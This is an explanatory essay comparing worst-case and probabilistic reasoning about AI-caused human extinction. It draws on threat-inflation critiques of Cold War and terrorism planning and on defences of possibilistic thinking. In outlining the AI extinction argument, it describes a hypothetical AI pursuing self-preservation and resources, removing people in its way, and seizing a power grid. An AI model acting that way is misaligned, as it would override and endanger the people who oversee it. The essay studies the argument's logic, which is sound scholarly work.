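# Worst-case and possibilistic reasoning in arguments about AI catastrophe

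## What "possible", "probable" and "worst case" mean in arguments about risk

Possibilistic reasoning means judging a danger by what could happen and how bad it would be, with little or no weight on how likely it is. Probabilistic reasoning weighs both likelihood and harm. Scholars of disasters and of national security disagree about when each is sound. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers warn that AI may cause human extinction, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely that is. Critics say these warnings start from what could happen and end by treating it as likely. Defenders answer that extinction is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify action.

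Two invented claims illustrate the difference between "possible" and "probable": that an AI system could seize control of a national power grid and lock out the operators, and that there is a 3 per cent chance of this happening before 2040. One successful attack in a realistic test would go a long way towards showing that a seizure could happen, but it would do much less to support the 3 per cent figure, since the same result is compatible with a chance of 30 per cent or of 3 in 100,000. Supporting a figure requires other evidence, such as how many grids an AI system can reach, how often intruders have tried and failed, and how fast operators have won back control after earlier attacks. Without that evidence, someone might ask superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

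A critic can dispute the 3 per cent figure by showing that the evidence favours another number, but to deny that a seizure could happen, they must point to a barrier that no attack can cross. Someone slides from possible to probable when they show that an event could happen and then speak or act as if they had shown it to be likely.

The sociologist Lee Clarke, who defends worst-case thinking, did much to shape the contrast between the two kinds of reasoning. Clarke's *Worst Cases* (2005) describes such thinking as putting consequences above probabilities, but the later article *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) adds that it does not ignore likelihood. This distinguishes it from probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an emotionally charged outcome would be and ignore how likely it is.

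### Senses of "possible"

The word "possible" has several meanings, so a speaker can show that something is possible in one sense while the audience takes it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with everyday examples of things that are impossible for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast. Fred, a suspect in a killing, cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him.

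An outcome can be possible in several senses. It is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. It is practically possible if people or machines could bring it about with existing technology, and epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out. A machine that kills every human being is logically possible, but so is one that travels faster than light. Requiring physical possibility excludes some of these cases but still allows many events that will never occur.

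Most warnings need the epistemic sense of "possible", which differs from the other senses. *Epistemic Modality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As long as nobody has a proof or a counterexample, it is possible for all we know that the conjecture is true, and also that it is false. But on the usual view, mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so one of those two possibilities is actually impossible.

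What is epistemically possible also depends on whose knowledge counts. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the wreck was at least thirty miles further south. Many readers feel that the mate said something false. If they are right, "it could happen" can be false even when nobody present knows enough to refute it, because they could have found the evidence against it by checking.

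In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav favours possibilities over probabilities for many climate predictions, but rejects the standard reading on which anything not known to be excluded counts as possible. A six-year-old may know nothing that rules out a neighbour of the same age hacking a computer that is offline and switched off, but that ignorance does not make the hack a possibility worth acting on. The standard reading is awkward when applied to AI, because the person who knows least about the technology can truthfully call the most outcomes possible. Katzav would instead count as possible only what is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are.

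That remedy is limited because, as Betz (2016) notes in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, we have no direct access to what is really possible. Calling an outcome really possible means claiming both that our knowledge does not exclude it and that our knowledge of the matter is complete. Few people could claim complete knowledge of a technology that nobody has yet built.

Possibilities also combine differently from probabilities. In possibility theory, a formal system that Katzav takes from logic and computing, every proposition receives a value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). For two propositions A and B, the rule for "A or B" is

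Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)),

whereas the probabilities of two outcomes that exclude each other add up:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose a writer describes ten ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, no two of which can both occur. If each has a probability of 1 per cent, the probability that one of them occurs is 10 per cent. If the writer has shown only that each is fully possible, meaning that it has a possibility of 1, then a catastrophe is also fully possible, but the first example alone was enough to show that. Full possibility is far from certainty, because an event and its opposite can both have a possibility of 1.

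### Probability without a record

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something, and it need not come from counting past cases. When people in AI circles ask for someone's "p(doom)", they want that person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, although people differ on which event and time span the term covers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sets a stricter standard, which is the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the current evidence. On this view, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty.

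Bostrom also shows how doubt about an analysis can raise the probability that comes out of it. Let X be a disaster and A the claim that the analysis of it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it has a hidden flaw, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it does. (These figures are invented.) The total chance of disaster is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original result, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are judgements.

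In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. A fire insurer with records of thousands of houses faces risk. Extinction by AI is a case of uncertainty, since no one can assemble a group of comparable cases.

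Knight observed that people put an opinion about unmeasurable uncertainty into the form "a successes in b trials" and then feel towards it as they would towards any other probability. He did not conclude that they should stop using such numbers, and he even held that, for a single isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. His distinction therefore gives a reason to doubt the precision of a p(doom), but it does not show that the number is meaningless.

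Later writers use the term "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A disagreement over values alone would therefore qualify. This report uses Betz's narrower definition, in which deep uncertainty is a situation where no reliable probabilities can be given.

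The word "risk" is now used well beyond Knight's meaning, and it can hide the difference between possible and probable. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five technical uses, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the probability of such an event, and its statistical expectation value. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) gives AI examples of the first two. "AI systems exhibiting power-seeking behavior pose a major existential risk" uses the word for an event, while a statement that the risk of a language model answering incorrectly is about 5 per cent uses it for a probability. Someone who accepts that AI is an existential risk, meaning that the event may occur, can later seem to have agreed that it is probable.

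Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's example, a 1 per cent chance of incorrect medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000 give an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson traces the use of "risk" to mean expected value to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, and reports that some risk analysts now regard it as the only correct use. The calculation needs a probability, so the claim that eight billion people could die is not enough to give an expected number of deaths. That number is eight million if the chance is one in a thousand, and less than a thousandth of one death if the chance is one in ten trillion.

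### Worst cases and inflated threats

In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke says that what counts as a worst case is a matter of culture, because people must first choose the benchmarks by which they recognise the worst. He had expected Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, to be worse than it was. In the worst-case scenarios, both Lake Pontchartrain and the Mississippi spilled into the city, but the river did not do so during Katrina.

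Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, adding one disaster to the list of possible outcomes can reverse a decision, however improbable that disaster is. (Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, is a different rule.) Betz cites Hansson's observation that, under deep uncertainty, the line between possible and impossible influences a decision as much as the choice of rule does.

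Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall, quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, define it more narrowly, as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays prompted largely by the Iraq war, uses this definition but acknowledges that many scholars find it imperfect. It requires a disinterested analysis for comparison, and people dispute the analysis of AI extinction. Motive is another difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing on China and climate change, distinguishes deliberate inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat to move people to act. Under the broader definition, which leaves out motive, a sincere speaker can also inflate a threat.

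### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the AI argument

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) names two forms besides extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a civilisation that survives but stays locked into a terrible form. Bostrom's classification also includes humanity surviving but never reaching technological maturity. The boundaries are unsettled, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost value with definitions based on lost potential. On any definition that includes extinction, an existential catastrophe is at least as probable as extinction and may be far more probable. A p(doom) of 20 per cent might include a 19 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship and a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

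The AI extinction argument is that companies may build systems more capable than people, with aims that their makers did not intend and cannot control. Kasirzadeh traces the usual version to two theses: any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and very different goals share sub-goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A system might therefore remove the people in its way without malice. Kasirzadeh also describes a slower path, in which smaller AI harms weaken institutions until a shock brings an irreversible collapse. Neither outline includes a probability, so "may" and "might" here could mean 90 per cent or one in a million.

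### Four forms of argument

People who warn about human extinction from AI fill that gap in different ways, and some leave it open. The scheme below for sorting their claims is original to this report, and the examples are invented.

- A bare possibility argument calls for action, and its only premise about likelihood is that the event could happen. "AI could wipe us out, so governments must halt its development."
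- A stakes argument holds that the harm is so large that even a small probability justifies action. "Even a one in a thousand chance of losing everyone is too high a price for better software."
- A stated estimate is a probability that comes without a derivation. "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 10 per cent."
- A derived estimate is a probability reached from stated premises, data or a model that others can check. "I give 50 per cent to such systems arriving by 2050, 20 per cent to their then having aims nobody intended, and 10 per cent to extinction if both happen, which makes 1 per cent."

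One writer can use several of these within a few lines. Bostrom first gives an estimate, reporting that figures of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century, from all causes, are fairly typical among those who have studied it, and concedes that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. Bostrom then says that perhaps the strongest reason for taking the risk seriously is how much is at stake, so that even a small probability could matter greatly in practice. Someone who rejects the percentages would still have to answer this second argument.

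It is easy to answer a bare possibility argument with another of the same kind. Betz, again drawing on Hansson, considers an opponent who replies that the proposed alternative might also lead to disaster. If AI could wipe us out, then halting AI could leave us without the cure for a plague that wipes us out. Betz regards both arguments as weak and preliminary, because each relies on only some of the possible effects. This reply also works against a stakes argument unless its author can say that the probability on one side is larger, or at least not vanishingly small.

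Stated and derived estimates differ only in degree, because every derivation starts from inputs that are themselves stated. In the invented example, all three inputs could be guesses, and multiplying them would not make them better supported. But the derivation lets a critic who thinks 1 per cent is too high say which input should be lower, and why.

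## The critics' case: how a danger that could happen comes to be treated as likely

The political scientist John Mueller has set out the threat inflation critique more fully than anyone else. He grants that most of the disasters people warn about could happen, but he argues that officials and experts describe a disaster, find that they cannot rule it out, and then plan and spend as if it were likely. *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) traces this habit through American foreign policy from the start of the Cold War to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His book *Overblown* (2006) compares the risk of being killed by an international terrorist with that of being killed by an asteroid.

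### How worst cases became plans

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviet Union was drawing American forces into Asia before a general attack on Europe. The invasion showed that a Soviet ally would use force, which made a wider war easier to imagine, but it was weak evidence that Moscow had planned one. Because of this fear, the American defence budget quadrupled, and NATO, until then an alliance mostly on paper, acquired a real army. Mueller (2015) notes in *The Dangers of Alarmism* that Soviet archives have since revealed no serious plan for unprovoked aggression against Western Europe.

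In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) describes how analysts made the most pessimistic assumptions they could about Soviet intentions and weapons, then assumed that Moscow would use those weapons to the greatest possible advantage. Each assumption makes sense as a precaution, but together they describe an enemy who is as bad as possible in every respect, and analysts using this method never had to ask how likely such an enemy was.

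In the 1960s, the US defence department concluded that a retaliatory strike would have to destroy about 20 per cent of the Soviet Union's population and 50 per cent of its industry to deter a major war. Analysts chose those figures because further bombing would have destroyed little more. They did not study what losses Soviet leaders would accept, or whether those leaders were likely to start a war under any circumstances.

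The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in the late 1950s of a "world of persistent danger" in which deterring general war would be hard at best. When the Cold War ended, he said that he had never called such a war imminent and that its likelihood had never been very large. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the warning would not have guessed the second.

Bernard Brodie was one of the few analysts to object at the time. He wanted the defence establishment to keep imagining far-fetched events but also to judge how likely they were. Otherwise, he wrote in 1966, planners would be assuming that the worst conceivable outcome was as likely as any other. He later complained about proposals that opened with "It is conceivable that", because the phrase is true of any event someone has conceived of.

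After September 2001 the same habit reappeared in counterterrorism. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over many years. Mueller and Stewart, in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), call this alarm understandable but fault the experts for dismissing the hypothesis that the attacks were an aberration, which fitted the same facts. Mueller, in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), cites two official reports from the late 1990s that had already warned against the worst-case scenarios then dominating American preparations for a domestic attack.

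The government's routines also kept improbable threats in front of its leaders. Every day, officials compiled a "Threat Matrix", a list of reported plots and rumours, and used it to brief the president. Nobody wanted to be the one who deleted the one real plot, so the list grew. One entry, a blackmail threat from the Philippines, came from an email that demanded an absurdly large sum in dollars and ended with "MUHAHAHA". Mueller quotes a regular reader of the list on its effect: "Your mind comes to be dominated by the horrific consequences of low-probability events."

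Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart compared the official picture of terrorists with the people the police had caught. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security described terrorists as relentless, patient and flexible. Mueller and Stewart reviewed fifty cases since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists had targeted, or appeared to have targeted, the United States. The case studies mostly portrayed the plotters as incompetent, and a police or FBI operative was involved in almost half of the cases. Islamist terrorists had killed perhaps sixteen people in the country in that time, all of them with guns.

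Such a sample could mislead, since the police may catch the clumsiest plotters. Mueller and Stewart answer that if many capable terrorists had remained undetected, there should have been more attacks. There may also have been few attacks because the new security measures worked. But Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few plots even before those measures took effect, when terrorists had every reason to hurry. This is evidence for their view, though it does not show whether the terrorists were weak or only temporarily disrupted.

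A prediction of disaster is hard to refute for a related reason. If the disaster does not come, the forecaster can say that the warning prevented it, whereas someone who was wrongly reassuring has no such excuse. Mueller thinks this gives experts and politicians a reason to err towards alarm. It is also harder to prove that a particular warning was inflated, because no disaster occurs whether it was prevented or was never coming.

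### A terrorist atomic bomb in twenty steps

*Atomic Obsession* takes as its example the fear that terrorists will build and explode a nuclear weapon. Some who warned of this said only that it was possible. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, called a terrorist bomb "not beyond the realm of possibility". Others estimated how likely it was. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade "more likely than not" on the current path. The physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, which compounds to about 89 per cent over ten years. Estimates like these may be far too high, but the people who give them are not ignoring likelihood.

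Mueller replies to the language of possibility by listing other things that are "not impossible". The British could decide one morning to fire nuclear missiles at Ohio, and monkeys at typewriters could eventually produce Shakespeare. His answer to the figures is a derivation. He takes what most experts regard as the likeliest route, in which terrorists make a crude bomb from stolen highly enriched uranium, and divides it into twenty barriers. The group must do the following, among other things:

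- find a poorly guarded source with enough uranium, and bribe insiders who stay loyal throughout;
- move the uranium across borders while police forces search for it and governments offer large rewards;
- assemble skilled and loyal scientists in a secret workshop, and build the bomb without testing it;
- smuggle a device weighing a ton or more into the target country and set it off.

Mueller then supposes that the terrorists have an even chance at each barrier, which he considers far too generous. Multiplying these chances gives a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all twenty. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the result is 1 in 3,486,784,401. If the terrorists made a hundred attempts with even odds at each barrier, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be below 1 in 10,000.

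The result is very sensitive to the odds assumed for each barrier. The first two rows below use Mueller's odds, and the others multiply higher odds in the same way.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | about 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50 per cent | about 1 in 1 million |
| 80 per cent | about 1 in 87 |
| 90 per cent | about 1 in 8 |
| 95 per cent | about 1 in 3 |

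Which row is right depends on what the number for each barrier means. The correct formula is

P(all twenty) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(20 | 1 to 19),

where each factor after the first is the chance of passing a barrier given that the group has passed all the earlier ones. A group that has already stolen uranium, kept its insiders loyal and crossed several borders has shown unusual skill, so its chance at the next barrier is probably better than that of an average group. Mueller says that he tried to make the barriers effectively independent, and admits that some of them may be linked. He replies that even a thousandfold correction to the longer odds would leave 1 in 3.5 million. But that correction is itself a guess, and raising each factor from one in three to 90 per cent changes the answer by a factor of more than 400 million.

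The number of barriers is also a choice. Mueller says he could have split some of them further, for example by separating the risk that the uranium is fake from the risk that the sale is a police trap. Splitting one barrier into three, each with the same even odds, would cut the terrorists' estimated chance of success to a quarter, even though their task would be the same.

Mueller calls this derived estimate tentative and perhaps only illustrative. Even so, someone who believes Allison's figure has to say which barriers are easier to overcome than Mueller thinks, or name another route. Mueller argues that two other routes, stealing a finished bomb and being given one by a nuclear state, are even less likely.

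### What Mueller says about possibility and likelihood

Mueller's position is narrower than his mocking tone suggests. In *Atomic Obsession* he says that good analysis should consider extreme possibilities, and he agrees with Allison that a catastrophe deserves concern even when its likelihood is small. He objects to inferring that a particular improbable event is likely because improbable events sometimes occur. For every one-in-a-million event that occurs, he writes, 999,999 equally improbable events do not. Good Authority, a political science site, similarly summarizes him as objecting to policies that focus "entirely" on worst cases.

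He also accepts that a stakes argument can succeed. If the chance of a terrorist atomic attack were 1 per cent, the level at which Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat a threat as real, Mueller would take it very seriously, but he thinks the chance is much lower. He argues that even a catastrophe can be improbable enough to ignore or postpone, as motorists ignore the possibility that a wheel will shear off at speed. In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller and Stewart (2010) apply this idea to terrorism in general and conclude that its risks are low enough to count as "acceptable" by criteria many regulators use.

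He says the odds for the bomb are not necessarily the calculated one in 3.5 billion, but are nothing like one in a thousand. He gives no exact threshold for acceptable risk, suggesting only that worried people might relax somewhere between one in a million and one in three billion per attempt. His critique therefore cannot settle whether a risk of, say, one in 10,000 is acceptable when the loss would be much greater than a city.

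In his 2015 address, Mueller acknowledges that governments sometimes underestimate threats and gives Hitler's Germany as an example. He suspects that the memory of that mistake, and of underestimating Japan before Pearl Harbor, encouraged governments to overestimate threats after 1945.

### Wider versions of the critique

The sociologist Frank Furedi regards the habit as a feature of modern culture, not only of security agencies. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argues that institutions have moved from asking how likely a harm is to asking what could possibly go wrong. They treat the unknown as a danger in itself, so a lack of knowledge becomes a reason to act. On this account, a worst case can guide policy with little evidence, and people come to see themselves as helpless. Clarke, whose defence of possibilistic thinking appeared a year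 earlier, agrees with Furedi about what such reasoning is but holds that imagining the worst can make people better prepared.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, has described how this change happens in a threat assessment. Analysts who know little about real enemies start from a weakness, such as an unguarded water supply, then invent an attacker who could exploit it and write a worst-case scenario. The scenario can help officials rehearse a response, but it misleads when readers take it for a forecast and treat what terrorists could do as what they will do. Jenkins's own early work shows how easily a writer can shift between the two claims. Mueller quotes warnings by Jenkins from about thirty years earlier. One says that new portable weapons "will" greatly add to the terrorist's arsenal, and another says that nuclear power "may" give terrorists weapons of mass destruction.

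Reasoning from possibility has a respectable defence in international relations theory. Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), distinguishes two schools of realism, a family of theories which hold that states compete for security because no world government protects them. Neorealists assume that states respond to the mere possibility of conflict. Since a state can never be sure of its neighbours' intentions, they think it prepares for the worst and puts military readiness ahead of longer-term aims such as economic growth. In what Brooks calls postclassical realism, states respond instead to the probability of conflict, which varies with technology, geography and economic conditions.

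If states acted on possibility alone, the United States would have to arm against Britain, whose submarines could kill millions of Americans. It does not, which fits the postclassical view better. But Brooks's distinction is mainly about how states behave. Evidence that they weigh probabilities in ordinary rivalries does not show how anyone should treat a danger for which we lack reliable probabilities.

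### Experiments on fear and detail

Psychologists have found at least two reasons why an audience might treat a described danger as likely. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested the effect of emotion in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one experiment, they asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 loss or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some participants imagined a 1 per cent chance of it happening and others a 99 per cent chance.

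The median payment to avoid losing money rose from $1 at a 1 per cent chance to $18 at 99 per cent, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. Someone who valued each outcome by its probability would pay about 99 times as much at 99 per cent as at 1 per cent. The people who imagined losing money fell well short of that but still responded strongly to the odds, while those who imagined the shock almost ignored them. The payments were hypothetical and the harm was mild, so the experiment does not measure how people respond to the prospect of extinction.

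The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect and applied it to public policy, including in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003). He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others, and some read a graphic description of the death. The risks differed tenfold, but the amounts differed by much less. Sunstein concluded that vivid dangers put governments under pressure to provide protection whatever the odds.

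Sunstein takes some small risks seriously. In his "case for fear", which Mueller cites, he observes that a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of a massive terrorist attack adds up to one in 5,000 over twenty years. Mueller replies that how much comfort people take from such odds depends on their temperament.

Detail can also make an event seem more probable, although every added detail makes it less so. For any two events A and B,

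P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both occur is also a case in which B occurs. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), showed how often people break this rule. In their best-known problem they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. About 85 per cent of respondents thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

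Tversky and Kahneman's study of forecasters is closer to threat assessment. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second group, given a cause for the suspension, rated the combination more than three times as probable as the first group rated the suspension alone.

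The two effects can work together in a scenario that is both frightening and detailed. Mueller adds evidence that people given two estimates of a risk by reasonably authoritative sources tend to adopt the higher one, whichever source it comes from. But none of these experiments shows that a given warning is false, since an audience may ignore the odds of a danger that is in fact likely. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error became less common when people thought about numbers of cases out of a hundred, so telling a story does not inevitably produce it.

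### Pinker's application of the critique to AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known attempt to apply this critique to AI in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He warns that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. His examples are the American fear of a "missile gap", which contributed to the nuclear arms race, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein had nuclear weapons. Pinker also argues that people have limited money and attention, and that a long list of possible catastrophes diverts both from dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, or leads people to give up.

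These arguments concern the downsides of worrying and would apply to any uncertain danger, so they do not show that the danger from AI is small. Pinker makes that case by questioning how the catastrophe would happen. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that a machine can have it without any wish to dominate. People who expect otherwise are, in his view, projecting the psychology of ambitious males onto computers. He also finds the standard scenario incoherent, because it assumes that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to defeat humanity would be too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

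In 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published further comments from Pinker as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, in which Pinker objects to the idea that a system with enough intelligence could do anything. He argues that solving real problems depends on particular knowledge and on slow trials in the physical world. He argued about the subject again in a 2026 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander.

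Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, answered Pinker in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence and Rational Optimism* (2018). His main reply is that the argument needs only the thesis about shared sub-goals that Kasirzadeh identified, not a machine that wants to dominate. Pinker's point that intelligence and ambition are separate is compatible with that thesis. A system could also understand what its makers meant and still have no motive to act on it.

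If Häggström is right, one of Pinker's objections fails and the scenario is coherent, but its probability is still open. Judging whether engineers would hand over control without adequate tests requires evidence about companies' incentives and behavior.

Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, questioned Pinker's scholarship in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019). Torres pointed out, among other errors, that Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who doubted that AI posed an existential threat, when Russell had publicly warned of it. This error weakens Pinker's appeal to expert opinion more than it weakens the argument about false alarms.

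Neither side in this exchange wrote down every step and put odds on each, as Mueller did for the terrorist bomb. No security scholar seems to have applied the threat inflation test to AI extinction in print. Mueller's works cover communism, nuclear weapons and terrorism, but not AI extinction, and Pinker, Häggström and Torres come from other fields. Part of the test would also be hard to apply to AI. Mueller and Stewart could count terrorist plots and deaths and compare them with deaths in bathtubs, but a critic of AI warnings has no count of past extinctions to compare with the forecasts. The critic would have to rely on the chain of steps, where the choice of odds matters most.

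### The planner's reply

People responsible for defence often answer that their job is to prepare for what they cannot rule out. Mueller quotes one official who compared it to keeping goal against an invisible ball and an unknown number of invisible players, when a single goal loses the match. A day without an attack then does little to reassure them. An FBI official said, "it's the one you don't take seriously that becomes the 9/11". Mueller replies that if nobody ever sees a ball or a player, there may be no game. But a goalkeeper who wrongly leaves the goal loses more than one who stays when there is no game.

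Some planners also argue that an attack becomes likely given enough time. An article published by NDU Press (2018), the press of the US National Defense University, reports that the investor Warren Buffett considered nuclear terrorism virtually inevitable and forbade his companies to insure against it. The article calculates that a 10 per cent chance each year for fifty years makes an attack almost certain. The arithmetic is correct, since the chance of escaping for fifty years is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of 1 per cent, but the result depends on the 10 per cent assumed at the start. If there were a dozen attempts in those fifty years, each with Mueller's more generous odds of about one in a million, the total chance of a successful attack would be about 1 in 87,000.

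The reply is stronger when the planner makes no forecast. A fire brigade can rehearse for a refinery explosion without predicting one, and the rehearsal is worthwhile if it is cheap or also helps with ordinary fires. Mueller accepts such precautions even though he thinks the danger is very unlikely. He supports securing and counting the world's stocks of bomb-grade material, and funding research that could trace a bomb to its source. He objects when a precaution is dangerous or very expensive, as when Allison was prepared, by Mueller's account, to risk a war with North Korea that might have killed a million people. And a planner with a limited budget still has to choose between dangers that nobody can rule out, which requires at least a rough judgement of which are more likely.

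## The case for worst-case thinking when probabilities are missing

Mueller wants planners to ask how likely a disaster is before they spend heavily on preventing it. Clarke starts from disasters for which nobody can answer that question well. In *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argues that past disasters, especially large ones, don't form a meaningful distribution like the one a fire insurer has, let alone a normal curve.

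Clarke also thinks that probabilities reassure people too easily. The idiolect blog post *Probability/Possibility* (2005) quotes a passage from *Worst Cases* in which he says that risks look safe to anyone who thinks in probabilities, because "almost any future big event is unlikely". Suppose there are a hundred independent kinds of disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening this year. A planner who dismisses each one as unlikely will usually be right about it, but the chance that at least one will happen is about 63 per cent.

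That calculation uses probabilities, so it is an objection to planners using them badly rather than to using them at all. The lack of records is a more fundamental objection, though its strength depends on the disaster. Floods and earthquakes do not follow a normal curve, but statisticians can fit other curves to long records of them. They have no such record for human extinction.

In the University of Chicago Press interview, Clarke says that possibilistic thinking should balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. Air passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know how badly a serious fault in mid-flight could end, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He also gives the example of life insurance, which people buy even though they will probably not die today. This example is weaker for his purpose because insurers know death rates very well. It shows that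 sensible people prepare for bad outcomes they think unlikely, but not what they should do when nobody knows the odds.

He also argues that individuals and organisations already reason from consequences, often without recognising it. But in the extract he says that governments almost always have an interest in avoiding such reasoning and offering reassuring probabilities instead. Mueller and Furedi, looking at terrorism and public health scares, thought governments reasoned this way too much. Both views could be right about different dangers, since officials who exaggerated terrorism also failed to prepare New Orleans for a flood that engineers had predicted.

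### Clarke's ways of disciplining the imagination

A method that lets people plan for anything they can imagine needs some way to reject bad scenarios. In part of *Worst Cases*, Clarke explains how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one, mainly by using counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if one detail had been different. In *Worst Case Disasters of the Past*, he applies this method to the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Perhaps a dozen things had to go wrong, and the planes would not have collided if any one of them had gone right.

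Mueller's example of a terrorist bomb has the same structure, with twenty barriers instead of a dozen mishaps. Tenerife shows that long chains of mishaps do sometimes occur, although with so many flights each year there are many chances for one to happen. The counterfactual is also useful to planners regardless of the odds. If each of a dozen failures was necessary for the disaster, fixing any one would have saved everybody, so planners can look for the cheapest one to fix.

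Clarke also advises people to distrust leaders who promise control and to build resilience in advance. He would move resources to the local level, because the first person to help in a crash is usually the passenger in the next seat. Local resilience suits disasters that leave survivors and undamaged places nearby. It might help against the smaller AI harms that Kasirzadeh describes, but it offers little against a catastrophe that kills everyone.

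In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Schneier (2010) objects that possibilistic thinking replaces risk assessment with speculation. People who feel they cannot wait for proof of a threat act as if it were imminent, which can cause a dangerous escalation. Clarke can reply that he asks for both possibilistic and probabilistic thinking, but this only helps if there is some probability to work with. Otherwise, the conclusion depends entirely on which possibilities people consider.

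### Betz's dilemma about what to count as possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz, who works mostly on climate forecasts, has asked how anyone justifies the claim that an outcome is possible. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), he describes a dilemma between two policies, which he calls modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. Inductivists count an outcome as possible only if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, while falsificationists count it as possible unless someone has shown that it is inconsistent. As the climate scientist Judith Curry explains, the first policy puts the burden of proof on the person who says that a disaster is possible, and the second puts it on the person who denies it.

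Inductivism can miss real dangers. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, gives an example from 2001, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea level rise entirely on climate models. Those models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, which scientists already knew to be important, so the range was too narrow. Betz calls this mistake the verificationist fallacy, which means treating something as impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible.

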